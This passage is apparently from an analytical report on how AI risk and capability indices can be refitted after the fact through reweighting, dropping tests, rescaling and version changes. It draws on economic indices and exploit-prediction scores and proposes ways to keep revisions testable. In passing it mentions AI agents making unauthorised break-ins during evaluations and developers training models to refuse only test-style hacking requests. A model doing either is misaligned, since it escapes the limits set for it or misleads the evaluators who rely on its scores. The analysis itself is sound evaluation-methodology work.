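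Because P and Q both dominate R, four of the six possible orders would still contradict the index with free weights, compared with five with fixed weights. But anyone could have predicted that R would do the least harm by looking at the three test scores, without combining them.

### What an index with free weights still forbids

If a publisher can choose any non-negative weights, it can rank either of two models first unless one dominates the other, meaning it beats the other on every indicator. Suppose an index has k unrelated indicators and each model is equally likely to win on any one of them. A given model then wins on all k with probability (1/2)ᵏ. Either model could be the dominant one, so the chance that one dominates the other is twice that, or 2^(1−k). With six indicators, the number in the Center for AI Safety's index, that chance is 1 in 32.

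Ten models make 45 pairs. An index with fixed weights and no ties predicts the order of all 45. If the weights can be changed freely afterwards and the index has six unrelated indicators, it predicts the order of only 1.4 pairs on average.

Real tests correlate, and positive correlation makes dominance more common. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of the six tests correlates at 0.5, one model dominates the other in 29% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.8, close to the average that Zhu found among capability benchmarks, the share is about 55%. An index of such tests could therefore fail even with free weights, for instance if weaker models regularly did more harm than stronger ones. That result would be evidence against a link between general capability and harm, but it would be little evidence about the weights, since nearly the same prediction would have followed from any one of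 the six tests.

Some rankings are impossible even when no single model dominates another. A fourth invented model, S, scores 58 for cyber, 48 for biology and 44 for deception. P beats S only on cyber, and Q beats S on biology and deception. But P's and Q's scores average 60, 50 and 45, which is higher than S's score on every test. With any non-negative weights, S therefore scores below the average of P and Q, so at least one of them ranks above it and S can come second at best.

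This assumes that the weights can't be negative. With weights of 0.2 for cyber, 0.3 for biology and −1 for deception, R scores −6.5, P −15 and Q −21, so R comes first. A laboratory that published those weights would be claiming that a more deceptive model is safer, and few readers would accept that. They might accept a change of sign for general capability, because there are respectable arguments in both directions. Ruling out negative weights therefore restricts a publisher only if it wrote down beforehand whether a higher value of each indicator means more or less risk.

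### How many records a weighted sum can match

Suppose the outcome is yes or no for each model, such as whether it took part in a break-in. The publisher scores each model with a weighted sum and predicts a break-in for every model that scores above a cutoff. If the publisher can choose the cutoff and six weights, positive or negative, after seeing the record, it can match any pattern of yes and no outcomes among seven models.

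The reason is that six weights and a cutoff give seven adjustable numbers, one for each model. If the target score is 1 for each harmful model and −1 for each harmless one, there are seven equations in seven unknowns. These have a solution as long as the models are in *general position*, meaning that their scores contain no exact coincidences, such as one model lying halfway between two others on every test. The targets can be any numbers, so the same argument shows that the seven models can be ranked in any of their 5,040 possible orders.

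With more models, some patterns become impossible. Thomas Cover worked out how many in 1965, in a result that the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* explain. For n models and k weights plus a cutoff, the number of yes/no patterns that a weighted sum can match is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 2ⁿ patterns in all. These are the results for six weights.

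| Models | Possible patterns | Share that some set of weights can match |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 50% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 17% |
| 46 | about 70 trillion | about 1 in 3.7 million |

EuroSafeAI's dashboard has 18 models, and the specimen test of the cyber index has 46 agents. A perfect match after reweighting would therefore mean nothing with seven models, very little with ten, and a great deal with 46. According to 37steps, a site on pattern recognition, Cover's result led to a rule of thumb, used by researchers for many years, that the number of features should be at most half the number of cases. By that rule, fitting the weights of an index with six indicators requires at least 12 models.

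The table allows negative weights, which gives the publisher more freedom to fit the results. In the invented example, the publisher can then find weights to match any of the eight possible patterns of harm for P, Q and R. If weights can't be negative, only five of those patterns can be matched, because R can't be above the cutoff when P or Q is below it.

Correlation between the indicators doesn't change Cover's count, as long as no indicator is an exact combination of the others, but it does make the fitted weights look strange. If two tests give nearly the same scores, the fit has to use the small differences between them, and may give one test a weight of 3 and the other −2.5. Opposite weights on two similar tests are a reason to be suspicious of the index.

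The table also counts only perfect matches, but a publisher would usually be happy with less. An index that sorted 40 of the 46 agents correctly would look impressive, and many more patterns can be matched that closely.

### A good fit from pure noise

When the outcome is a quantity, such as break-ins per million hours, the usual way to fit weights is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the index accounts for.

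Imagine ten models with ten rates of harm, and six indicators that are random numbers. Once the fit has accounted for the average rate, the ten outcomes can vary in nine independent ways. Each random indicator accounts for one ninth of the variation on average, just by luck, so the expected result is

R² = k / (n − 1) = 6/9, or about 0.67

The fitted index would correlate with harm at about 0.8 and would have no value at all for the next ten models.

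The formula holds however strongly the indicators correlate, as long as weights can be positive or negative and no indicator is redundant. Requiring non-negative weights helps by lowering the expected R². For unrelated random indicators, it falls from two thirds to one third, because on average half of them happen to point the wrong way and get a weight of zero. For positively correlated indicators, it falls even further.

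Adding cases helps even more. When the weights can take either sign, the expected R² from six random indicators is 0.35 for 18 models, 0.13 for 46 and 0.006 for 1,000. The currency model that Sachs, Tornell and Velasco fitted after the Mexican crisis had seven coefficients and 20 countries, so random numbers would have explained about a third of the variation. Their model explained much more than that and still failed in 1997. The formula accounts for the number of coefficients but not for the other variables and functional forms that a researcher considers before settling on a model.

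### Other changes that do the same work

A publisher can keep a promise never to change its weights and still reverse the order of P and Q. The next table shows three ways to do this, with the reweighting for comparison.

| Change | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: equal weights | 50 | 53.3 | 25 |
| Cyber weight raised to 0.5 | 57.5 | 50 | 26.3 |
| Biology dropped | 60 | 45 | 25 |
| Cyber measured on a scale from 20 to 80 | 56.7 | 51.1 | 20.6 |
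| A safeguards indicator added (P 60, Q 10, R 20) | 52.5 | 42.5 | 23.8 |

Each change has a plausible reason. The biology questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Guessing may earn 20 points on the cyber test, and the best human experts may score 80. Weak safeguards make misuse easier. None of these reasons involves the break-ins, and a reader who saw only the revised index would have no cause to object.

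Adding an indicator can allow even the last result that the index ruled out. If the safeguards scores were 5 for P, 10 for Q and 100 for R, equal weights on the four indicators would give R 43.8, Q 42.5 and P 38.8. R would rank first, although P and Q still beat it on all three original tests.

The laboratory can also avoid a failed prediction by changing a threshold. Suppose it had labelled every model scoring above 52 as high-risk. Q had the label and P did not, so P's break-ins were a miss. If the laboratory lowers the threshold to 45, both models have the label and the miss becomes a correct warning. The laboratory can also redefine the outcome. Researchers did this, for better reasons than most, when they compared the Global Health Security Index with age-adjusted excess deaths.

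If the laboratory has two defensible options for each of the weights, indicators, scales, threshold and outcome, it has 32 versions of its test. A useless index will pass at least one of them much more often than the 5% false-positive rate the laboratory would report.

The laboratory doesn't have to try all 32 versions for this to matter. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish two ways researchers get misleading results. One is fishing, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. In the other, which they think is much more common, a researcher runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They write a test with choices φ fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data. In the problematic kind, T(y; φ(y)), the choices depend on the data.

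An honest laboratory can easily end up in this position. After a year in which P caused the most break-ins, its staff decide that hacking skill must matter more than they thought, and they raise the cyber weight once. They did not search for weights that fit the results. But if Q had caused the most harm by helping someone make a toxin, they would have raised the biology weight for equally sensible reasons. Because they remember making one careful change, they may sincerely mistake the fit for evidence.

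Gelman and Loken discuss a case that is close to dropping an indicator. Petersen and colleagues studied whether men's arm circumference, together with their social status, was related to their views on redistributing wealth. When they measured those views in the United States with the questions from their Danish study, the result was not statistically significant. Two of the questions correlated poorly with the rest, perhaps because they sounded odd to Americans. After the team removed them, the result became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but point out that the team made this one after seeing the data.

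Rubin (2017), in *the garden of forking paths*, gives a similar example of a researcher who drops a survey question because it lowers the consistency of the scale in the current sample. With another sample from the same population, the researcher might have kept it. The same goes for an index builder who removes a test because its results don't agree with those of the other tests on this year's models.

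Some repairs are legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, argued that scientists are often right to keep a theory that has run into trouble and adjust something around it, as long as the adjustment predicts something new. Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory with repairs that met this standard, because each could fail. In the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and observers used those calculations to find Neptune. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet to explain the motion of Mercury, but nobody ever found it.

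Lakatos called a series of repairs degenerating if each one only accounted for facts that were already known. Raising the cyber weight so that P ranks above Q is a repair of this kind if the new weights are not used to predict anything else. It could do more than fit known facts if the laboratory used the new weights to rank models whose harm nobody had counted yet.

### The leading index as people saw it at the time

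The Leading Economic Index for the United States has a much longer history of revision than any AI index. It combines ten indicators, such as building permits, share prices and new claims for unemployment benefit, and people use it to forecast recessions. Researchers drew up the first list in 1938, and the list has changed several times since. Government agencies also keep correcting the statistics behind the indicators. The index for a given month can therefore mean either the number forecasters saw at the time or one calculated years later with better data and a different list.

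Early evaluations of the Composite Leading Index used revised numbers. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) used the numbers available when each forecast would have been made, and found "a substantial deterioration of forecasting performance". The revised index helped to predict industrial production, but the version forecasters had at the time did not. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the people who maintained the index had chosen its indicators partly for their fit to past data.

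McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003) examined that suspicion in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. Both worked for the Conference Board, the business research group that now publishes the index, so they had an interest in the answer. They used 407 monthly vintages, the last from October 2002, to forecast growth in a broad measure of current economic conditions. Their baseline predicted that growth from the measure's own past growth. They then added the leading index and recorded how much the average squared error fell across 36 forecasting equations.

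| Forecast period | Reduction in error, revised index | Reduction in error, index as published at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | 34% | 8% |
| 1968–1988 | 37% | 8% |
| 1989–2002 | 20% | 10% |

Over the whole period, the revised index looked about four times as useful as the index available to forecasters at the time. McGuckin and Ozyildirim emphasise that the original numbers still helped, since they reduced the error in 33 of the 36 equations. But when they used the same kind of equation as Diebold and Rudebusch, they also found that the index failed in real time. The result depends on the equation and on what it predicts, and McGuckin and Ozyildirim chose both after the 1991 failure. Their choice is still a forking path, although they give sensible reasons for it, including that growth over several months suits an index designed to predict several months ahead.

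They also held the list fixed to test whether changes to it were to blame. The Conference Board had introduced a new list in 1996. With the data available at the time, the 1989 and 1996 lists did about equally well between 1989 and 1996, reducing the error by 16% and 17% respectively. When the period was extended to 2002, the newer list still reduced the error by 12%, while the older one increased it by 2%. The newer list therefore gained its advantage after the Board had chosen it, which is decent evidence of a real improvement, though only for one change over about six years.

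It also means that fitting the list to the past can't fully explain the gap between the two columns. With the 1989 list held fixed, the revised data reduced the error by 14% between 1989 and 2002, but the original data increased it by 2%. Correcting the underlying statistics can evidently make an index look better in hindsight even if its list of indicators doesn't change. An AI laboratory could get the same effect by rescoring old test results with a better grader.

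Comparing index values from different releases can mislead a reader. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Continued to Decline in December* (2026) gave a value of 97.6 for December 2025, and its *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in June* (2026) gave 99.1 for June 2026. Comparing the two suggests a rise of 1.5%, but the later release reports a fall of 0.3% over those six months. The Conference Board had said in *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Inched Up in April* (2026) that it would recompute the entire history for the June release. The value for April 2026 was 97.4 in that earlier release and became 99.2 two months later. The growth rates barely changed, so the revision would not have misled anyone who used a single release.

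The index also gave what looks like a long false alarm. Reuters' *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024) reported in February 2024 that, for the first time since the summer of 2022, the index was not signaling a recession, even though it had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row. The recession had not arrived by then. The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) explained that six of the ten indicators had made positive contributions over the previous six months. The Conference Board no longer forecast a recession for 2024, but still expected growth to slow to nearly zero.

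The Conference Board says the index leads turning points in the economy by around seven months, but this signal lasted about a year and a half. If the Board had recorded a twelve-month deadline when the signal appeared, the prediction would have failed in the summer of 2023. With no deadline, the signal could end without the prediction being counted as a failure.

One false alarm doesn't discredit the index. McGuckin and Ozyildirim show that it turned before the economy did at every peak and trough since 1959. But they also note that the 1996 list of indicators removed two false signals from the index's history, so part of that record comes from hindsight. If a future list leaves out the indicators that fell most after 2022, the latest false alarm could disappear from that history too.

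### Chile's fall in the Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Chile fell from 34th in the 2014 edition to 41st, 48th and then 57th, before recovering to 55th in 2018, according to Scroll.in's *World Bank to review Chile's Ease of Doing Business ranking*. Most of the fall came while the socialist Michelle Bachelet was president. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted to apologise to Chile because the Bank had kept changing its method.

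In *Doing Business*, a post on his website, Romer then recalculated the rankings. He decided in advance to use every variable available for all five editions, and applied the same method to each year. Chile fell 5 places instead of 21, so the rest of the published fall came from changes in what the Bank measured.

Romer warned readers not to rely too heavily on the exact figure, because other methods held constant across editions would give different ranks. For example, between the last two editions, Chile fell under his method but rose under the Bank's, although neither method changed over that year. Romer also kept only the variables that appeared in all five editions, which leaves out any the Bank added to fill gaps in the old index.

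Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, did a similar calculation for 2006 to 2018 with a fixed set of countries. They also found that Chile's large movements came almost entirely from changes in method rather than changes in Chilean law. The gap between the published and recalculated ranks was much smaller for most other countries, so Chile is an extreme case.

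Romer soon withdrew any suggestion that staff had acted for political reasons, and the Bank commissioned an audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, checked the calculations for Chile and 12 other economies and found no manipulation. They also found a sound economic reason for each major change. (The Bank ended the series in 2021, after investigators found improper changes to the data of some other countries.)

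The audit shows how much a change of method could move a score. A new measure of insolvency law raised Chile's score for resolving insolvency from 31.5 to 47, and a new checklist lowered its score for getting credit from 68.8 to 50. Eight of the eleven changes lowered Chile's score and two raised it. Most other economies lost points too, and Chile's overall score moved by no more than 0.4 points relative to the average economy in any year.

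This can be consistent with Chile's fall of more than 20 places, because Morck and Shou compared Chile with the average of all economies, which was about 60 when Chile scored about 71. Chile's rank depends on the countries with similar scores. If those countries lost less than the average economy did, Chile could drop many places while hardly moving against the average.

In the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018), Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the World Bank, defended the changes. He wrote that they followed an outside review and wide consultation, and that a shift in one country's rank was no reason to revisit them. He is right that the Bank shouldn't have reversed a change because it disliked the effect on Chile, since that would have meant choosing the method by its result.

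Sandefur and Wadhwa doubt that the Bank was ever so indifferent to results. They argue that if the same innocent choices had lifted Chile to first place, the team would surely have looked at its method again. Gelman and Loken make the same point in another setting. A ranking can affect which methods are kept even if nobody set out to produce a particular ranking.

Devarajan also said that the Bank discouraged comparisons of ranks across a change of method. That is honest, but it means the index can't support claims that a country has improved, the use governments cared about most. Changing the method also weakens any test against outcomes, such as whether countries that reform see more new companies in the following years. When part of the change in a score comes from a new checklist, researchers can't tell a failed reform from a changed measurement.

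### If refitting is how models learn

A statistician might find this complaint odd, since weather models, credit scores and the item response models behind some AI indices all improve when people refit them to new data. If a laboratory saw that P caused the most break-ins but kept equal weights on principle, it would be ignoring the best evidence it had.

The statistician is right that the revised weights may well predict next year's harm better than the old ones, and a company choosing a model today should probably use them. But last year's harm can't be cited as proof that they predict well, because the weights were revised after that harm was known.

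With fixed weights, a good index that orders 75% of pairs correctly is about 17 times as likely to pass the specimen test as a useless one. If the laboratory can instead choose six weights, positive or negative, after seeing the break-ins, it can almost always find a set that makes a useless index get 16 of the 23 pairs right and pass. The good index will pass too, so a pass no longer helps to tell them apart.

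This argument weakens as the number of cases grows. If a laboratory had records for 1,000 separately tested products, six random indicators would explain only 0.6% of the variation in harm. An R² of 0.3 would then be strong evidence of a real relation, even if the laboratory had fitted the weights to those same records. Old data can therefore support new weights when cases greatly outnumber choices. But those choices include the indicators that the laboratory tried and dropped, which publishers rarely report. AI indices also cover far fewer than 1,000 cases.

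Holding back some cases while fitting the weights can preserve a test, but only if nobody looked at those cases when choosing the indicators, scales or outcome. Three models are too few to hold any back. The laboratory that raised the cyber weight to 0.5 chose that weight using its only year of evidence, so its new index cannot be tested until someone counts the harm that P, Q and R do in the following year.

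## Revising an index while keeping it testable

An index that was never revised would avoid the problem of refitted weights, but it would soon go out of date. The best models would reach the top of every scale, known errors would remain in the questions, and the index would not measure dangers that nobody had foreseen. The publisher needs a way to fix these problems that still allows the index to be proved wrong.

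### Good reasons to revise

A test is *saturated* when the best models score close to its maximum, and it then has little effective influence. If the leading models all score between 96 and 98 on a test with a weight of 10%, it can separate them by at most 0.2 points on the index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that Artificial Analysis removed three tests that AI developers had long cited in their marketing from its composite of general capability.

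Replacing a saturated test needs more care in a risk index, because high scores by every model on that test may be the index's most alarming result. Suppose all models score 95 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge that has a third of the weight. If the publisher replaces it with a harder test on which they all score 40, every model's risk score falls by about 18 points, although no model has become safer.

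A simpler reason to revise an index is that some of its items are faulty. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the programs that models wrote for SciCode, a scientific programming test, only 60 seconds to run, so slow but correct programs counted as failures. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. New hazards also justify a change. Unauthorised break-ins by AI agents during evaluations are an obvious addition to any cyber index that tests only refusals and hacking skill.

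The last reason is that developers respond to the index. Anyone who knows the weights can work out which training will raise a score most. If the model really improves at the skill being tested, the score should rise. But a developer could teach a model to refuse only the kinds of hacking request that appear in a test. Its risk score would then fall by more than the risk, so weights that predicted harm well last year would predict it less well this year.

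### Nine versions in eleven months

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index measures capability, not harm, but its public record of revisions is unusually detailed. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions between January and November 2026, counting minor releases. The biggest recent change was version 5, in October. The table compares version 5's weights with those of version 4.3, from September.

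| Test | What models have to do | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks that produce files | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% | 10% |
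| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | – | 15% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research at the command line | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10%, harder subset |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalling facts without inventing any | 15% | 15%, revised |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 10% | 10%, revised |
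| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |

Only 35% of the weight in version 5 is on unchanged tests, with 35% on altered tests and 30% on new ones.

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it 57 on version 5. These changes, all within two months, reflect revisions to the index rather than changes in the model's ability. A chart of the top scores across versions would also wrongly show AI getting much worse in the late summer of 2026. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The top score was 53 when version 4.3 came out in September and 58 when version 5 launched.

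The reported gap between proprietary and open-weight models needs similar care. Artificial Analysis announced that the gap had widened from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. Four tests account for nearly all of the new gap.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.75 |
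| HLE-Diamond (revised Humanity's Last Exam) | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | at most 28 | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt, harder subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

The limit of 28 is the best FrontierCode result that Artificial Analysis reports for any open-weight model. These four tests carry half the weight and contribute at least 11 of the 12 points, while the other half adds less than a point. Two of the four are new and two are revised, so none was in version 4.3 in its present form.

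Some of the revisions would widen almost any gap between models. The physics subset leaves out 30 of 70 questions because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. If Opus and Kimi can both solve those 30, their 16-point gap on the subset would be 9 points on the full set. The gap between effort settings of the same model also grew. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points from its lowest to its highest setting on version 5, compared with 20 on version 4.3, and GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20 instead of 10. Widening by the same proportions would turn a 3-point gap into one of about 4 to 6 points. The rest of the increase presumably comes from choosing tests on which Kimi does especially badly.

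If both gaps describe the same models on the same day, the new version accounts for all nine points of the widening, because no model changed. The announcement most naturally reads that way, but it doesn't give Kimi's score on version 4.3, which is needed to check. The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi as open, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights scored 32, 26 points behind the leader.

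Someone choosing a model for research work may well prefer version 5, but the announcement isn't evidence that open-weight models lost ground in October.

### One scale for old and new models

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5. It describes the index as a single, consistent scale, estimated with item response theory, on which readers can compare models released years apart. An old model and a new one need not have been run on the same test, as long as other models link the tests by having been run on both the old ones and the new ones. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots the Progress Index against release dates and uses the Intelligence Index to show each company's current best model. This division is sensible because buyers want up-to-date tests, while people studying the history of AI want a steady scale.

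The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, works in a similar way. It applies the item response formula given earlier to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability θ rises. Epoch estimates every model's θ and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together, choosing the values that best fit all the results, so nobody sets weights by hand. A benchmark has the most influence on a model's estimate where the curve is steep, and the curve is about 25 times as steep at a score of 50% as at 99%. Saturated benchmarks therefore lose influence without anyone removing them. According to *LLM Benchmarks*, a personal website that uses the index, the index combines 37 benchmarks, and each model on the site has results on 4 to 21 of them.

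The statistical model fixes only relative positions, so Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains beside its copy of the data. If the first fit gives those two models θ values of 1.0 and 3.0, and an older model 0.2, the older model's index is 130 + 20 × (0.2 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 122. If new benchmark results then raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.2, the older model's index rises to 122.7, although nobody has retested it.

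Real scores shift in the same way. An earlier Epoch table had GPT-4 at 125.8, while Globaia's copy has it at 122. OpenAI's o1 moved from 142.3 to 142.7 between two of Epoch's tables. These changes are small, but they affect claims about the speed of progress. If both GPT-4 figures refer to the same version of the model, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew from 24.2 points to 28, which raises the measured progress over the same period by 16%.

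The latest fit is probably the best one for describing the past, since it uses the most evidence, but a test of predictions must use the fit that existed when the prediction was made. Results that arrive after an incident can change the score of the model involved, and the people running new benchmarks may have chosen them because of the incident. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* calls the method an early attempt, and Epoch AI plans to make the benchmark results it combines more strictly comparable.

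A long, smooth scale can also suggest more precision than it has. *The AI progress number that always* builds a similar index and compares it to the SAT, an American entrance exam whose questions change while its scores stay comparable. The best available model's score has risen by nearly 1,900 points on that scale in three and a half years, and by 52 on Epoch's scale over roughly the same period. Each number has meaning only on its own scale. *General capability* argues that capability has no natural unit, so stretching the vertical axis can turn a straight line into a curve. A linked scale can show that one model ranks above another, but equal steps on it need not mean equal increases in ability, let alone in danger.

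### A severalfold rise in Concordia's indices

Readers may mistake a change in a risk index's scale for an emergency. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its monitoring platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in a headline that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The platform's first report, less than a year earlier, had found rises of 17% to 50% over twelve months.

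It is unclear whether version 2.0 kept the old tests, scales and formula, and so how much of the rise, if any, came from changes in method. The models may have become much riskier by Concordia's standards, and they did become more capable during those months. But the new version and the sudden jump came in the same summer, which is a reason to ask for the calculation before quoting the rise.

A harmless-looking change can produce such a jump by itself. Suppose a risk score rises from 60 to 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, an increase of 10%. If the publisher decides that scores below 58 indicate no meaningful risk and moves the zero to that point, keeping the maximum at 100, the same two scores become 4.8 and 19.0, and the 10% increase becomes 300%. Percentage changes only make sense on a scale with a true zero, which few risk indices have.

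Concordia published its report on the first quarter of 2026 in May, before version 2.0. The models in that report would be a good set to score under both versions. Most of the rise comes from newer models if their indices stay about the same under version 2.0, and from the change in method if their indices also rise several-fold.

### How to make the change

The publisher should first archive the current version's scores, raw results, questions, grading software and formula, with a date. Many of these parts can change. In August 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade answers on three tests, which raised scores slightly. An outside website, *AA Intelligence Index*, still keeps version 4.3.2 scores from 24 October in a separate field from the version 5 scores, so readers can compare the two for any model that has both.

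The publisher should write down the reason for a change before anyone calculates the new ranking. A standing rule is better, such as removing a test from the index when the five best models have averaged above 95 on it for two quarters. People who check for faulty questions should review every question without knowing which models answered it incorrectly, so that they don't look hardest at the ones their favourite model got wrong.

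Revising an index without looking at the results can be difficult when the aim is to separate the models better. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in June that it had chosen newer versions of two tests partly because they separate the leading models better, which nobody can know without looking at results. The publisher can at least choose the tests using one group of models and report the new ranking for another group.

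The publisher should then score the same models under the old and new rules and show both sets of scores. In this invented example, a laboratory replaces its cyber index and scores four models both ways.

| Model | Old index | New index | New index on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 40 | 22.5 | 40 |
| V | 50 | 32.5 | 60 |
| W | 60 | 27.5 | 50 |
| X | 70 | 37.5 | 70 |

The average is 55 on the old index and 30 on the new one, and the old scores are spread exactly twice as widely. To link the two series, the laboratory matches the averages and the spreads:

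linked score = 55 + 2 × (new score − 30)

A fifth model, Z, comes out later and is given only the new tests. It scores 45, which the link converts to 85. The highest risk score therefore rises from 70 to 85, which is at least the right direction. Without the link, a careless reader would think it had fallen to 45.

V and W have changed places, and no linking formula that preserves the order of the new scores can change them back. The correlation between the two versions is 0.8, so they agree fairly well but don't measure quite the same thing. The laboratory should report the reversal, because only the old version predicts that W would do more harm than V. If the correlation had been 0.3, a linked series would have been misleading and the new index would have needed a new name.

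Four models are also too few for a reliable link. If the laboratory leaves out each model in turn, Z's linked score ranges from about 82 to 88. Z also lies outside the range of the four models, so the laboratory is assuming that the relation between old and new scores continues beyond them. That assumption is most doubtful when the old test was saturated, because its top scores were squeezed together.

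The laboratory should publish the link's two constants and keep them fixed, so that adding later models doesn't change earlier scores. Artificial Analysis does something similar for AA-Briefcase, which rates models through pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model enters the index and converts it with a fixed formula, (rating − 500) / 2000. The best rating, 1812, becomes 0.656 and contributes 9.8 points at a weight of 15%. The company reserves the right to change the formula's constants, which would call for a new version.

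The laboratory should keep running the old version of the index until all its open predictions about that version are resolved. Otherwise, it could avoid a failed prediction by deleting the version halfway through the year. The new version's record includes only outcomes after its release, regardless of how it would have scored on earlier harm.

### Five versions of an exploit forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) follows much of this procedure. A working group at FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a daily estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit each known software flaw in the next 30 days. The first version used 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet. The second, released in March 2022, used over a thousand. Three more versions followed in March 2023, March 2025 and June 2026.

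In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues tested the third version on data from after its training period. They fitted it to records up to 31 October 2022, left a one-month gap, scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December, and counted exploitation attempts over the next 30 days. They tested the two older versions and CVSS on the same 30 days.

A security team cares about *coverage*, the share of exploited flaws that it repairs, and *efficiency*, the share of its repairs that went to exploited flaws. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both across all cut-offs. A random ranking scores roughly the share of flaws that attackers exploit, here around 0.04, whereas it would score about 0.5 on the area under the ROC curve.

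| Ranking | Area under the precision-recall curve | Coverage when repairing about 15% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3 | 0.05 | 33.5% |
| EPSS 1 | 0.30 | – |
| EPSS 2 | 0.43 | 69.9% |
| EPSS 3 | 0.78 | 90.4% |

EPSS 3's probabilities also did well, with a Brier score of 0.016. Jacobs and colleagues call this very low without giving a baseline, but forecasting 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.040.

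The comparison is a little unfair to the older versions. The first version predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. The group switched to 30 days because that suits the way companies schedule repairs. That is a good reason, unrelated to which version wins, but it means version 1 was tested on a prediction it wasn't built to make. The group also added sources of attack data for version 3, and an older model fitted to fewer sources may do worse partly because the definition of an attack had widened. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors miss attacks for which nobody has written a detection rule, and can't tell criminals from researchers.

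Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3's accuracy had declined slightly over two years, which was the reason for version 4. It also compares version 4 with a common policy of repairing every flaw that CVSS rates at 7 or more. That policy covers about 75% of exploited flaws but requires repairing half of all flaws. Version 4 gives roughly the same coverage by repairing 6% of all flaws.

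Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives scores of 0.514 for version 4 and 0.633 for version 5 on the same data from 4 May 2026. This is weaker evidence than the 2022 test, because Empirical helps build EPSS and sells support for it, and the announcement doesn't give the end date of version 5's training data. Scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same outcomes, so the drop from 0.78 for version 3 to 0.51 for version 4 doesn't show that EPSS got worse. By 2026 the attack data included malware and detections on individual computers, and a random ranking scored about 0.025 instead of 0.04.

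Outsiders have tested version 4 with archived scores. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ranked newly published flaws by their scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. They then counted how many of those flaws entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later entered the catalogue | EPSS 4 selected | CVSS selected |
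|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

In the first period, EPSS alone selected 14 of the 40 and CVSS alone selected three. If the two rankings were equally good, a split at least that favourable to EPSS would happen about 0.6% of the time. In the second period, only three flaws separate the rankings, so the result is almost no evidence about which is better. The catalogue also records a different, much rarer outcome than the one EPSS predicts.

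The CVSS results depend partly on how ties are broken. So many flaws score exactly 9.8 that an arbitrary rule, earliest publication first, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. With the luckiest choice among them, CVSS would have caught nine, still well short of 16. In early 2026 it could have caught between one and five, depending on the choice. A publisher whose index produces many equal scores should therefore include the tie-breaking rule in the filed test.

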